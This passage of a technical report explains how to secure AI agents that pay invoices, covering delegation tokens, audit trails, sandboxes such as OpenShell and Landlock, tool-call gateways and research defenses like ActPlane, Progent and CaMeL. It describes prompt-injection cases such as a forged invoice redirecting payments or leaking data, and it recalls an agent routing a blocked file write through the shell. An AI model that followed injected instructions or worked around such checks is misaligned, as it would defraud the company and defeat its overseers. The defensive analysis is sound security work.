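Attenuation alone does not protect a shared budget. Suppose the agent starts four sub-agents and gives each one permission to pay up to €20,000 a day. None of them has more authority than the agent, but together they could pay €80,000 a day. The gateway therefore has to add up payments for the whole chain, which it can do only if every token identifies the chain it belongs to.

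This is manageable while one company runs the authorisation server, the agents and the gateway. It becomes much harder when the company's agent delegates work to another firm's agent, which may use a third firm's tools. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August proposal to the IETF, explains that an ordinary token's permissions are fixed when it is issued. Often, only the issuer's policy ensures that a later agent in the chain has no more authority than an earlier one, and a service in another company can't verify this from the token.

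Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one firm's token allows "payments:write" and another's allows "transfer.create", a program can't tell which is narrower. Token exchange lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but Darinor calls the result "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, three or four steps down the chain, which person authorised which agent to do what. Delegation across several organisations is still at the prototype stage.

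### Reconstructing the chain afterwards

If services can't verify a whole chain before they act, a good record might at least show later who was responsible. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The person has no way to find out which of the three agents made the mistake or who owes a refund.

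Under their proposal, every participant would keep its own record. The user's software would record the request and any approvals, each agent would record its actions and the tasks it passed on, and each service would record what it did. Requests would carry a shared identifier so that an auditor could later join the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing records separately from the agent, since an agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence to anyone else. Participants could also register records in a public log, which would make it hard to deny later that a record existed.

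For the invoice agent, such a trail could link a disputed payment to the officer who approved it, or show that nobody did. The proposal does not cover enforcement, so the trail would provide proof after the fact but would not stop the payment.

The idea has had a slow start at the IETF. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to prepare a new working group, and the IETF declined on 6 July. AUDIT got a session in November, with an agenda that excluded presentations of solutions and gave most of the time to use cases and what a working group should cover.

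Other work is further along, but little of it is finished. In July, the WIMSE group was collecting final comments on its format for workload credentials, and the IETF's meeting notes list November as the target for completion. The OAuth group held extra meetings in the autumn to examine whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold for agents (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Flanagan cautions that many of the proposals under discussion have no official standing.

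NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for advice on a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) NIST has not yet decided whether the project will include a demonstration.

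### Strangers on the open web

The gateway and the agent belong to the same company, which can register one with the other. An online shop, however, gets visits from agents it has never encountered, run by people it doesn't know. NIST considers this case harder because the shop has little control over an agent's identity and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

One partial answer is for agents to sign their web requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website, and the agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key. The service fetches the public key and checks the signature. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth is working on a standard for this. A valid signature shows which operator's system sent the request, but not which customer the agent is acting for or what that customer has authorised.

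*Workload Authorization Grant*, a 2026 draft whose authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses a similar problem for services that require a login. Once a service trusts a platform that hosts agents, it can admit any agent the platform vouches for, subject to the service's own access rules. An administrator doesn't have to register each agent. The draft covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other standards.

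A service might also want to know an agent's history. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up facts such as its safety certificates and past incidents. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added ways to tie an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Such facts are only as reliable as whoever supplies them. For example, Google's A2A protocol lets agents publish a signed "agent card" that lists their skills and operator. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the signature does not make the card's contents true, so a dishonest operator can still publish a false one.

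All these schemes depend on the operator's cooperation, and an agent can visit a site as if it were a person. Arkose Labs reports that 97.7% of agent sessions do not disclose themselves. This is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be, because Arkose sells bot detection and its count depends on how well it can recognise undeclared agents.

Sites could block every agent without a recognised credential. Otsuka and colleagues expect that to shut out hobbyists and small organisations along with attackers, because having a credential depends more on having the resources to manage it than on being trustworthy. They also expect company employees whose agents are blocked to move those agents to unmonitored channels. They haven't measured this, but it is plausible, since people already work around office firewalls. They suggest strong checks only where the risk is high. For example,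 a shop could let any agent compare prices and require proof of authority only for purchases.

### The people behind the agents

Identifying agents makes it easier to find out who is liable for a mistake, but it can also reveal private information about the people who use them. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions reveal far more about the person than the website visits do. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, different companies could combine what they learned about its user.

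Flanagan also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A hotel needs to know that the agent may spend €200 and that the payment will arrive. A supplier who gets an email from the invoice agent needs to know that the email comes from the company, but not which officer started the agent.

An agent can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement such as "I hold a valid credential" without revealing anything else. But Otsuka and colleagues note that every check still leaves a trace of when it happened and who asked for it, and a company's agents may produce enough of these traces for someone to map what they do. Privacy also conflicts with auditing, because an investigator has to be able to link events together and privacy requires that others can't. The survey found no framework that achieves both auditing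 and privacy.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the agent a different identifier for each service and let only the issuer know which person the identifiers belong to. Services could not use the identifiers to pool their data, but a court could still order the issuer to name the person after a fraud. However, users would have to trust the issuer with a very sensitive list. The balance is easier to strike for payments by a company, because the company trades under its own name and its bank already knows who it is. The case for detailed identification is much weaker when a private person's agent is only looking something up.

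### The confused deputy

Suppose the company has done everything right, but a forged invoice tricks the agent into paying a criminal's account. The token is genuine, the signature matches, the software is the approved version and the officer works in finance. All five of the gateway's checks pass, but none can detect that the agent is now following somebody else's instructions.

This problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler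 was the deputy of the title because it used one party's authority on another's instructions.

Hardy's remedy was to hand over a file's name and the right to use it together. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to supply their own permission to write there, and the compiler would use that permission instead of its own. Similarly, the company could give its invoice agent no general right to pay. When the purchasing department approved an order, its system would issue a token valid for one payment of €3,200 to the account on file for that supplier. The forged invoice would come with no such token, so the agent could not pay it, however convincing it was. This would be a big improvement, but a fraudster could still get a false order approved or a supplier's account changed on file.

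Common agent software falls short of this design. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connection between agents and outside tools and data. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can typically use every tool on it, and its tool calls carry no reference to the approval that justified them. The July 2026 version of MCP refined its use of OAuth and OpenID Connect in six ways, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes as clarifying who trusts whom in an MCP system. Clearer trust between servers makes them harder to impersonate, but it would not help an agent that a forged invoice has already fooled.

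If someone copies an agent along with its key, the gateway can't tell the copy from the original because both pass the same checks. Locking the key into hardware makes it harder to copy. Noticing that someone has redirected an agent requires intent detection.

Credentials also protect only the services that require them. The invoice agent runs on a server with other programs, some of which may have left their own keys in readable files. NIST warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may still find these forgotten keys and use them to gain more access. Narrow tokens are therefore of limited use unless something also restricts which files and programs the agent can reach on that server.

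## How do sandboxes limit what an agent can touch?

Without a sandbox, an agent on a laptop typically has access to the user's network connection, files and any credentials in memory, as Ableidinger points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (2026).

A sandbox removes most of this access. It can do so because ordinary programs cannot use the disk or the network card directly. They have to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can block the call.

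### Reading one file

Suppose the agent wants to read an invoice. The harness starts its file tool, which makes a system call to open the file. In a typical Linux sandbox, the request then has to pass four checks:

1. A system-call filter, called seccomp, checks whether the program may make this kind of request at all.
2. The container determines whether the file exists from the program's point of view. A container gives a group of programs their own view of the machine, with only the folders that someone has placed in it.
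3. Ordinary file permissions determine whether the user account that runs the tool may read the file.
4. Landlock, a Linux security feature, compares the file's location with a list of folders that the program may use.

If the agent asks for a salary file, the request normally fails at the second check because the container doesn't include the personnel folder. If someone has mistakenly put the company's whole shared drive into the container, Landlock still blocks the request.

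Many older Linux access controls are available only to administrators. Salaün (2024) writes in *Landlock* that people therefore wrote policies separately from the programs they applied to, and the policies were broader than necessary. Landlock lets any program restrict itself, so the software that launches an agent can set limits that fit the task without administrator rights.

A forged invoice may change what the agent tries to do, but it doesn't affect these checks. NVIDIA notes that Landlock works at a lower level than prompt injection, and that an agent can't use a link to a forbidden file to gain access to that file.

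### Sending one payment order

A network request is harder to judge because the kernel mostly handles addresses and encrypted data. Sandboxes therefore often send outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that inspects each request and forwards the ones it allows.

NVIDIA's runtime, OpenShell, works this way. When it runs an agent in a container on a single machine, the container has no network connection of its own, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains. The only way out is a private channel to a program called the supervisor. When the invoice agent's payment tool sends an order, the supervisor:

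1. checks that the policy allows this program to contact this server;
2. looks up the server's address and rejects internal addresses that the policy does not permit;
3. decrypts the request, which is possible because OpenShell makes programs in the sandbox trust its own certificate;
4. checks whether the policy allows this type of request, such as submitting a payment but not deleting one;
5. adds the real credential and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.

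OpenShell recognises a program by its hash, which it records the first time it observes the program running. If the agent later replaces the payment tool with its own program under the same name, the hashes no longer match and the supervisor refuses the connection. The agent can't bypass the proxy either, because the container has no other connection.

### Containers, filters and virtual machines

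Containers add little overhead because they share the kernel of the machine they run on. Sharing a kernel is also their main weakness, since a program that exploits a kernel bug may escape. System-call filters reduce this risk by blocking kernel functions that an agent rarely needs. For example, OpenShell's filter stops programs from mounting disks, loading code into the kernel or reading another program's memory.

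A micro virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine. The extra kernel takes time to start and uses memory, but this overhead has become fairly small. Amazon reported in 2020 that its Firecracker software could start a micro virtual machine in about an eighth of a second, with about 5 MB of memory on top of what the system inside it used.

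| Mechanism | What it limits | Main weakness | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Which files, programs and connections are visible | Shares the host's kernel | Low |
| System-call filter | Which kinds of request a program can make to the kernel | Cannot tell one file from another | Very low |
| Landlock | Which folders a program can read or change | Does not check what a program does with data it may read | Very low |
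| Micro virtual machine | Nearly all contact with the host | Depends on the virtualisation software | Moderate |
| Outbound proxy | Which servers a program can reach, and with which requests | Can forward harmful content in a permitted request | A short delay per request |

Engineers usually combine these mechanisms, which are all widely used for ordinary software. OpenShell can use containers or micro virtual machines as the outer boundary and also applies the other checks. For an agent that pays one company's invoices on a dedicated server, a well-configured container is probably enough. A micro virtual machine is easier to justify when agents run code from strangers or when several customers share a machine.

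### Keeping credentials outside

The bank password should stay outside the sandbox, because anyone who stole it could use it on another computer, where the sandbox's limits don't apply.

OpenShell therefore gives the agent a placeholder, a meaningless string that the payment tool uses as if it were the password. The supervisor replaces it with the real password only in requests to a server and path that the company has approved for that password. If an attacker stole the placeholder, the bank would not accept it.

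This prevents theft of the password but not its misuse. If a hijacked agent tries to pay a criminal, the supervisor will still attach the real password, so the company still needs the payment gateway's limits.

### Child processes and sub-agents

Agents often start other programs. The invoice agent may write a script that opens every invoice in the folder, and the script may start a program that converts PDFs to text. If the sandbox covered only the original process, the agent could escape it by using another program to do the forbidden action.

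Linux prevents this by passing seccomp and Landlock restrictions on to every program that a restricted program starts. A child process can add restrictions but cannot remove them. In the Gemini CLI experiment described earlier, the agent used the shell to write a file that its file tool had blocked it from writing. A kernel restriction would have applied to both the shell and the file tool.

A sub-agent that runs in the same sandbox as its parent has the same limits. But if the harness asks a cloud service to start the sub-agent on another machine, the original machine's kernel cannot restrict it, so the service has to apply a policy at least as strict as the parent's. In its launch article for OpenShell, NVIDIA warned that sub-agents can otherwise inherit unintended permissions.

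### Rule 1 as a policy

Taken literally, rule 1, which allows only the invoice folder and the bank and mail servers, would stop the agent from working, since every program has to read system files and the harness has to reach the model. A workable policy might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only folders | Invoices, system programs and libraries | The agent can read invoices but not alter them |
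| Writable folders | An empty working folder | The agent can keep notes and temporary files |
| Servers | Payment gateway, mail server, model provider | All other connections fail |
| Programs | One named program for each server | Only the payment tool can contact the payment gateway |

The policy names the company's payment gateway instead of the bank, so the agent cannot bypass the limits in rule 2. It also shows, as the original rule did not, that a third party, the model provider, receives the contents of the company's invoices unless the company runs the model itself.

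The last row works well only if the payment tool is a standalone program. If it is a Python script, the policy has to name the Python interpreter, so any other Python script that the agent writes could contact the payment gateway too.

### OpenShell from alpha to regular releases

NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially. It runs existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex unmodified. The first version was an alpha that NVIDIA described as "proof of life", according to Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*. Its support for Kubernetes, the standard system for managing containers across many servers, was experimental.

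On 28 September, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with hardware monitoring by a companion product, Sentry. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations backed it. Version 0.1.2 was available by the next day. The 0.1 series introduced a regular schedule of stable releases, and 0.1.7 followed in early November.

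OpenShell now has four main parts, which NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes:

- **The sandbox** contains the agent, its harness and its tools.
- **The supervisor** checks outgoing requests and holds the credentials. Each sandbox has one.
- **The Gateway** creates sandboxes and distributes policies to them. It has nothing to do with the payment gateway in the invoice example.
- **The policy prover** uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within boundaries that the operator has set. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

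In early versions of OpenShell, described in NVIDIA's guide *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. In the current design, the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, and a small runtime inside it starts the agent. This is safer because an agent that broke its restrictions inside the sandbox would still not have the credentials or control of the proxy.

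Before the agent starts, the runtime confirms that it is not running with administrator privileges and that the kernel supports the necessary restrictions. It then installs its first system-call filter, and the supervisor verifies the boundary. Finally, a new process applies Landlock and the remaining filters to itself before becoming the agent, so the agent's code never runs without the restrictions.

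Policies deny access by default. If the agent tries to reach a server that the policy does not list, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to a human operator. An approval lasts until someone deletes and recreates the sandbox, so a series of reasonable approvals can leave a sandbox with broad access. Operators can change network rules while the agent is running, but they must create a new sandbox to change the file rules.

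NVIDIA says that companies including IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow had adopted OpenShell by December. Adoption does not show how well a sandbox withstands a capable attacker, so OpenShell still belongs in the grade "available but little tested". LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) also judged in October that its cost and the effort of managing it looked considerable.

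### Which early gaps remain

Tigera praised the basic design but said the alpha did not cover communication between agents, agent identity, or communication between sandboxes. Trend Micro also criticized how OpenShell handled MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. If the policy allowed an agent to contact a billing server over MCP, OpenShell forwarded the request without examining what the agent was asking the server to do. Both companies sell security products, and Tigera's product fills the gaps it listed, but NVIDIA's documentation acknowledged the same limits at the time.

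NVIDIA has since closed part of the MCP gap by letting the supervisor inspect MCP traffic and allow a tool to read records but not change them. The supervisor still can't detect whether a permitted message contains a poisoned instruction. If the invoice agent asks another agent to "update the supplier's account as discussed", the request has the same form whether it is legitimate or comes from a forged invoice.

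Progress on identity is also partial. Each sandbox now has its own signed token for contacting the Gateway, and since version 0.1.6 the Gateway will not start unless the operator has set up authentication, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. These measures identify the calling sandbox, but they do not show a bank or another company which principal the agent acts for, so rule 3 still needs the delegated tokens described in the previous section.

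The Gateway now manages groups of sandboxes with separate permissions, and the network restrictions prevent one sandbox from contacting another directly. NVIDIA's security guide lists every configurable control, and none governs what one agent may ask another to do, so most of this gap remains.

### Sandboxes built into coding agents

Several coding agents now include sandboxes. Claude Code and Codex, for example, can both run shell commands under restrictions that the operating system enforces regardless of what the model outputs. In March, NVIDIA argued that the protections in Claude Code and Cursor were valuable but sat inside the agent they were meant to restrain. This is true of system prompts and approval settings, but less so of these sandboxes.

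The more important difference is that these built-in sandboxes mainly enclose the commands the model issues, while the harness runs outside with the user's own access. OpenShell encloses the harness and its plugins too. This protects against a malicious plugin or an agent that edits its own settings, but it adds another system to install and maintain. The built-in sandbox is a sensible start for a developer who supervises one coding agent, while OpenShell is worth the extra work for an agent that pays invoices unattended.

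Tools also differ in what they do when their built-in sandbox can't run. Some continue without protection. GitHub's Copilot app, whose local sandbox appeared in September, stops with an error instead, according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an October article by the software consultancy Convective. The Copilot sandbox does not apply to sessions in the cloud or on remote machines.

### Rules that depend on several actions

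A sandbox can easily stop an agent from opening a file, but it has more trouble enforcing a rule such as "run the tests before saving a new version of the code", because whether the agent may save depends on what it has already done. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how common such rules are and built a system to enforce them.

They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents, and found 1,361 rules in them:

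| What is needed to check the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Judging reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| Examining the contents of files | 38% |
| Observing one operation, such as deleting a file | 29% |
| Remembering several operations | 16% |

Checking each tool call separately cannot determine whether an agent has broken the 16% of rules that depend on several operations. It can also miss violations of the 29% that concern one operation. For example, if the agent writes a script that deletes a folder and then runs it, the call that runs the script contains only an instruction to run it.

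*ActPlane* checks operations in the kernel, so it detects the deletion whichever program performs it. The agent, or another model, translates each written rule into a short formal one, which *ActPlane* enforces with eBPF programs in the kernel. *ActPlane* tracks earlier events by attaching labels to programs, files and connections. For example, a program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, and a rule can stop any program with that label from using the network.

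An agent can write its own rules, but only to add restrictions. It cannot change the rules that someone loads before it starts, and its sub-agents inherit all of its rules.

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and had a coding agent generate five sequences of actions for each. Two obeyed the rule, and three broke it directly, through a script, or behind a harmless-looking command. *ActPlane* detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three alternatives detected between 34% and 40%: a language model that judged each tool call, pattern matching of the kind used in Claude Code and Codex, and a system that tracked data between tool calls. All three alternatives missed nearly every violation hidden behind a harmless-looking command.

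Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so these percentages do not measure how often real agents break rules in ways that tool-call checks miss. *ActPlane* wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the alternatives. Most of *ActPlane*'s errors came from poor translation of the written rules. After the translating model revised the rules behind the missed violations once, detection rose to 94.7%.

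When *ActPlane* detected a violation and told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, the agent complied 97.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal. An agent that receives only "permission denied" may treat the refusal as a technical fault to work around.

With 32 rules, *ActPlane* slowed a recorded agent session by 1.9% and compilation of the Linux kernel, a demanding programming job, by 6.5%. The highest overhead in the tests was 8.4%. *ActPlane* is a prototype, but its results suggest that companies can check every operation in the kernel without slowing their agents much.

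### Policies that fail silently

A mistake in a policy file may go unnoticed because the agent still works normally without the missing restriction. In September, GitHub released a tool that checks companies' Copilot settings because, as Convective reports, malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

OpenShell has several settings that can create a false sense of security:

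- **Logging without blocking.** When an operator writes rules for individual web requests, the default mode, "audit", records violations but lets them through. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to avoid breaking the agent's work, but someone then has to remember to switch to "enforce".
- **Missing request rules.** If an entry names a server but not the type of traffic to inspect, the agent can send that server any web request, including one that deletes data.
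- **Skipped folders.** By default, OpenShell may skip a file rule that it cannot apply and continue with a warning. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start.

The last problem was worse in an earlier version of OpenShell, which by default continued without Landlock protection if the kernel did not support it, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. The current version does not start without a minimum set of Landlock restrictions. It also requires Linux 6.2 or newer, because Landlock in older kernels could stop a program from writing to a file but not from emptying it.

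Convective advises companies to try to break their own policies after every change, using a script. For rule 1, the script would run inside the sandbox and try to read a file in the personnel folder, change an invoice, contact an unlisted server and send a forbidden request to the payment gateway. All four attempts should fail. The test takes a few seconds and shows whether the sandbox enforces the intended restrictions, which a review of the policy file can't show.

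### Allowed services with outside effects

An agent can still leak data even if rule 1 is perfectly enforced. The rule lets the agent contact only the mail server, but that server will deliver a message to anyone. If the agent is tricked by a forged invoice into emailing the supplier list to a criminal, every connection complies with the rule. NVIDIA warns that data could be stolen through any server the agent is allowed to contact, and Trend Micro notes that OpenShell would log such a theft as approved traffic.

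The same limit appeared in a separate test of *ActPlane* on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and *ActPlane* prevented 78 of these cases. In some of the other 28, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a service it was allowed to use. The harmful change happened inside the service, which *ActPlane* did not monitor.

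The company can reduce what the agent can reach by replacing general services with limited ones. Instead of a full mail account, the agent could have a tool that only replies to suppliers already on file. It couldn't then write to a stranger, but it could still send one supplier another supplier's bank details. Preventing that requires checking what each message contains and where the information came from.

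## How can each action and data flow be checked against a policy?

A tool-call gateway examines each request that the sandbox permits, before a tool carries it out. To enforce rule 4, some systems also track where the information in a request came from.

### How a gateway handles a payment order

Tool calls are easier to check than ordinary text because they have a fixed form. An agent can phrase an email in countless ways, but a payment order always names a tool, a supplier and an amount. When the invoice agent orders a payment, the gateway:

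1. holds the order and reads the tool's name and its arguments, such as the supplier and the amount;
2. adds facts that the agent can't alter, such as its verified identity and the day's total so far;
3. evaluates the policy's rules for this tool;
4. returns "allow", "deny" or "ask";
5. records the order, the decision and the version of the policy.

"Allow" sends the order to the bank, "ask" holds it until a person decides, and "deny" stops it. A denial should give the agent a reason, since agents in the *ActPlane* tests complied far more often when they got one. An order should also be denied if it matches no rule or arrives while the policy software is down. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls denying orders during an outage the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees.

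Rule 2 could look like this:

```
when the agent orders a payment of AMOUNT to SUPPLIER:
    if AMOUNT is not greater than 0:
        deny
    else if paid_today + AMOUNT > 20,000:
        deny, "This would exceed the daily limit"
    else if paid_today_to[SUPPLIER] + AMOUNT > 5,000:
        ask a finance officer
    else:
        allow

when a payment goes to the bank:
    add AMOUNT to paid_today and to paid_today_to[SUPPLIER]

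at midnight:
    set all totals to 0

for any other request:
    deny
```

The gateway has to check and update the totals in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two orders that arrive at the same moment could both pass because neither is in the total yet. The gateway also has to recheck the daily limit after an officer approves a payment, because the agent may have made other payments in the meantime.

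### Why the gateway needs a memory

Suppose an agent tries to pay one supplier €3,000 three times. The first payment passes. The second would bring the supplier's total to €6,000, so it goes to a finance officer. If the gateway kept no totals and asked for approval only when a single payment exceeded €5,000, all three payments would pass and the supplier would receive €9,000 without anyone's approval.

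Kaptein and colleagues extend this idea to an agent's whole path, meaning all the steps it has taken so far. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The check uses the agent's identity (A), its path (P), the action it proposes (s), and information that the gateway keeps about all of the company's agents (Σ) to calculate the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can ban an agent from sending email, but it can't make the ban start only after the agent has read a confidential file.

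Rule 2 needs Σ if several agents spend from the same budget, because no single agent's path contains all the payments. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each may have acted within its own permissions, and the problem can be detected only from a record of both agents' actions.

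For most rules, the gateway can keep a few values per task, such as the number of steps, the most sensitive data the agent has read, and whether a person has given approval. It then doesn't have to reread the whole path before each action.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

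Combining scores this way treats the risks as independent and can make a large set of policies too strict. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would block. The paper acknowledges this problem but reports no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein works, but the scores there express how serious a concern is, not measured probabilities. Rule 2 avoids these difficulties because each payment either exceeds a limit or does not. Companies should probably use yes-or-no rules wherever they can.

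### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

A company can keep its policies separate from the gateway's code by writing them in a policy language. Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is not an AI agent, is an open-source program that other software can query for a decision. Its rules are written in a language called Rego. Cedar, a language from Amazon, has statements that permit or forbid a type of action, with conditions introduced by "when" or "unless". Cedar refuses every request that no "permit" statement covers. *RAISE* (2026), a study of language models that write Cedar policies, includes this rule in its instructions to the models.

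Both are in wide use for ordinary software. Neither updates a running total when it evaluates a request, so for rule 2 the gateway would have to keep the totals and supply them with each request. Both are available for building a gateway for agents but have been little tested in that role.

### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, describes a policy language designed specifically for agents. Each rule has three main parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. In one example, when an agent is about to transfer money, it has to ask the user first if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider its plan. The conditions can refer to earlier steps, so a rule could add up the payments within a task.

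Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings:

- **Code:** the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs that an agent tried to run on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky instructions.
- **Household robots:** they prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of SafeAgentBench, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
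- **Self-driving cars:** the cars obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios tested.

The checks took milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in these tests, so the results show that the language can express such rules but are weak evidence that it protects against unanticipated risks. *AgentSpec* also runs inside the harness, so a separate gateway is safer for payments.

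*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that the minimum permissions an agent needs change with each task. A *Progent* policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and a language model writes a new policy for every task. If a finance officer asks the agent to pay invoice 118 from the supplier Adler, the policy might allow it only to read that invoice and pay Adler.

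The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more, but an attacker may have written some of what the agent reads. *Progent* therefore passes each proposed policy to a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together. The solver searches for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically; otherwise it needs approval. For example, the agent could restrict its payment to the €3,200 on the invoice without asking, but if a forged invoice led it to propose a second recipient, that change would need approval.

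Shi and colleagues tested *Progent* with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy, so a careful user might do better. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

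*Progent* can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Its rules check the arguments of one call at a time, so enforcing a daily limit requires a separate mechanism. Both systems are prototypes.

### Separating instructions from data

*Progent* limits what a deceived agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, aims to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without reading untrusted data, which is left to a quarantined model that can't use any tools.

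In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program before anyone opens an email or invoice. For a request to answer the next supplier query, the program might be:

```
email   = read_next_query()
invoice = find_invoice(supplier = email.sender)
answer  = ask_quarantined_model("Answer the question",
                                email, invoice)
send_email(to = email.sender, body = answer)
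```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. An instruction in the email to pay a new account may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no payment step, so the attacker can change only the text of the answer.

That text could still do damage, for example by revealing another supplier's bank details. CaMeL therefore uses a form of information-flow control. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

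### Rule 4 with labels

To enforce rule 4, the company could give each supplier's account number a list of permitted readers: the company, the bank and that supplier. When the agent combines values, the result may go only to readers who appear on all of their lists. Suppose Adler emails a question, and a second supplier, Birk, is also on file:

| Value | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Adler's email | Company, Adler |
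| Adler's account number | Company, bank, Adler |
| Birk's account number | Company, bank, Birk |
| Answer based on Adler's email and account number | Company, Adler |
| Answer based on Adler's email and both account numbers | Company |

The mail tool's policy is that every recipient must be a permitted reader of the message. The agent may therefore tell Adler which account it has on file for Adler, but it can't send Adler the answer based on both account numbers. It can't send either answer to a stranger.

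The labels depend on what the quarantined model received, not on what it wrote. If the program gave it the whole invoice folder, even "We will pay on Friday" would carry every supplier's restrictions, and the interpreter would refuse to send it. The program should therefore fetch only Adler's invoice. This precaution is needed because the interpreter enforces a stricter rule than secrecy itself, which depends on comparing pairs of runs.

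Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. An account number from the company's supplier file would be trusted, while one from an emailed invoice would not. If the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, a forged invoice can't redirect a payment. The amount is harder to protect because it usually comes from the invoice. The company would have to accept untrusted amounts within the limits of rule 2, or take the amount from a purchase order.

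### FIDES and the cost of strict policies

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), uses similar labels but doesn't require a complete program in advance, because the planning model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about the data.

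The planning model can also read a variable's contents, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy may forbid it to make payments. FIDES allows an exception for answers that can carry very little information. For instance, the quarantined model might answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker could make that answer wrong, but could hardly fit a new instruction into it.

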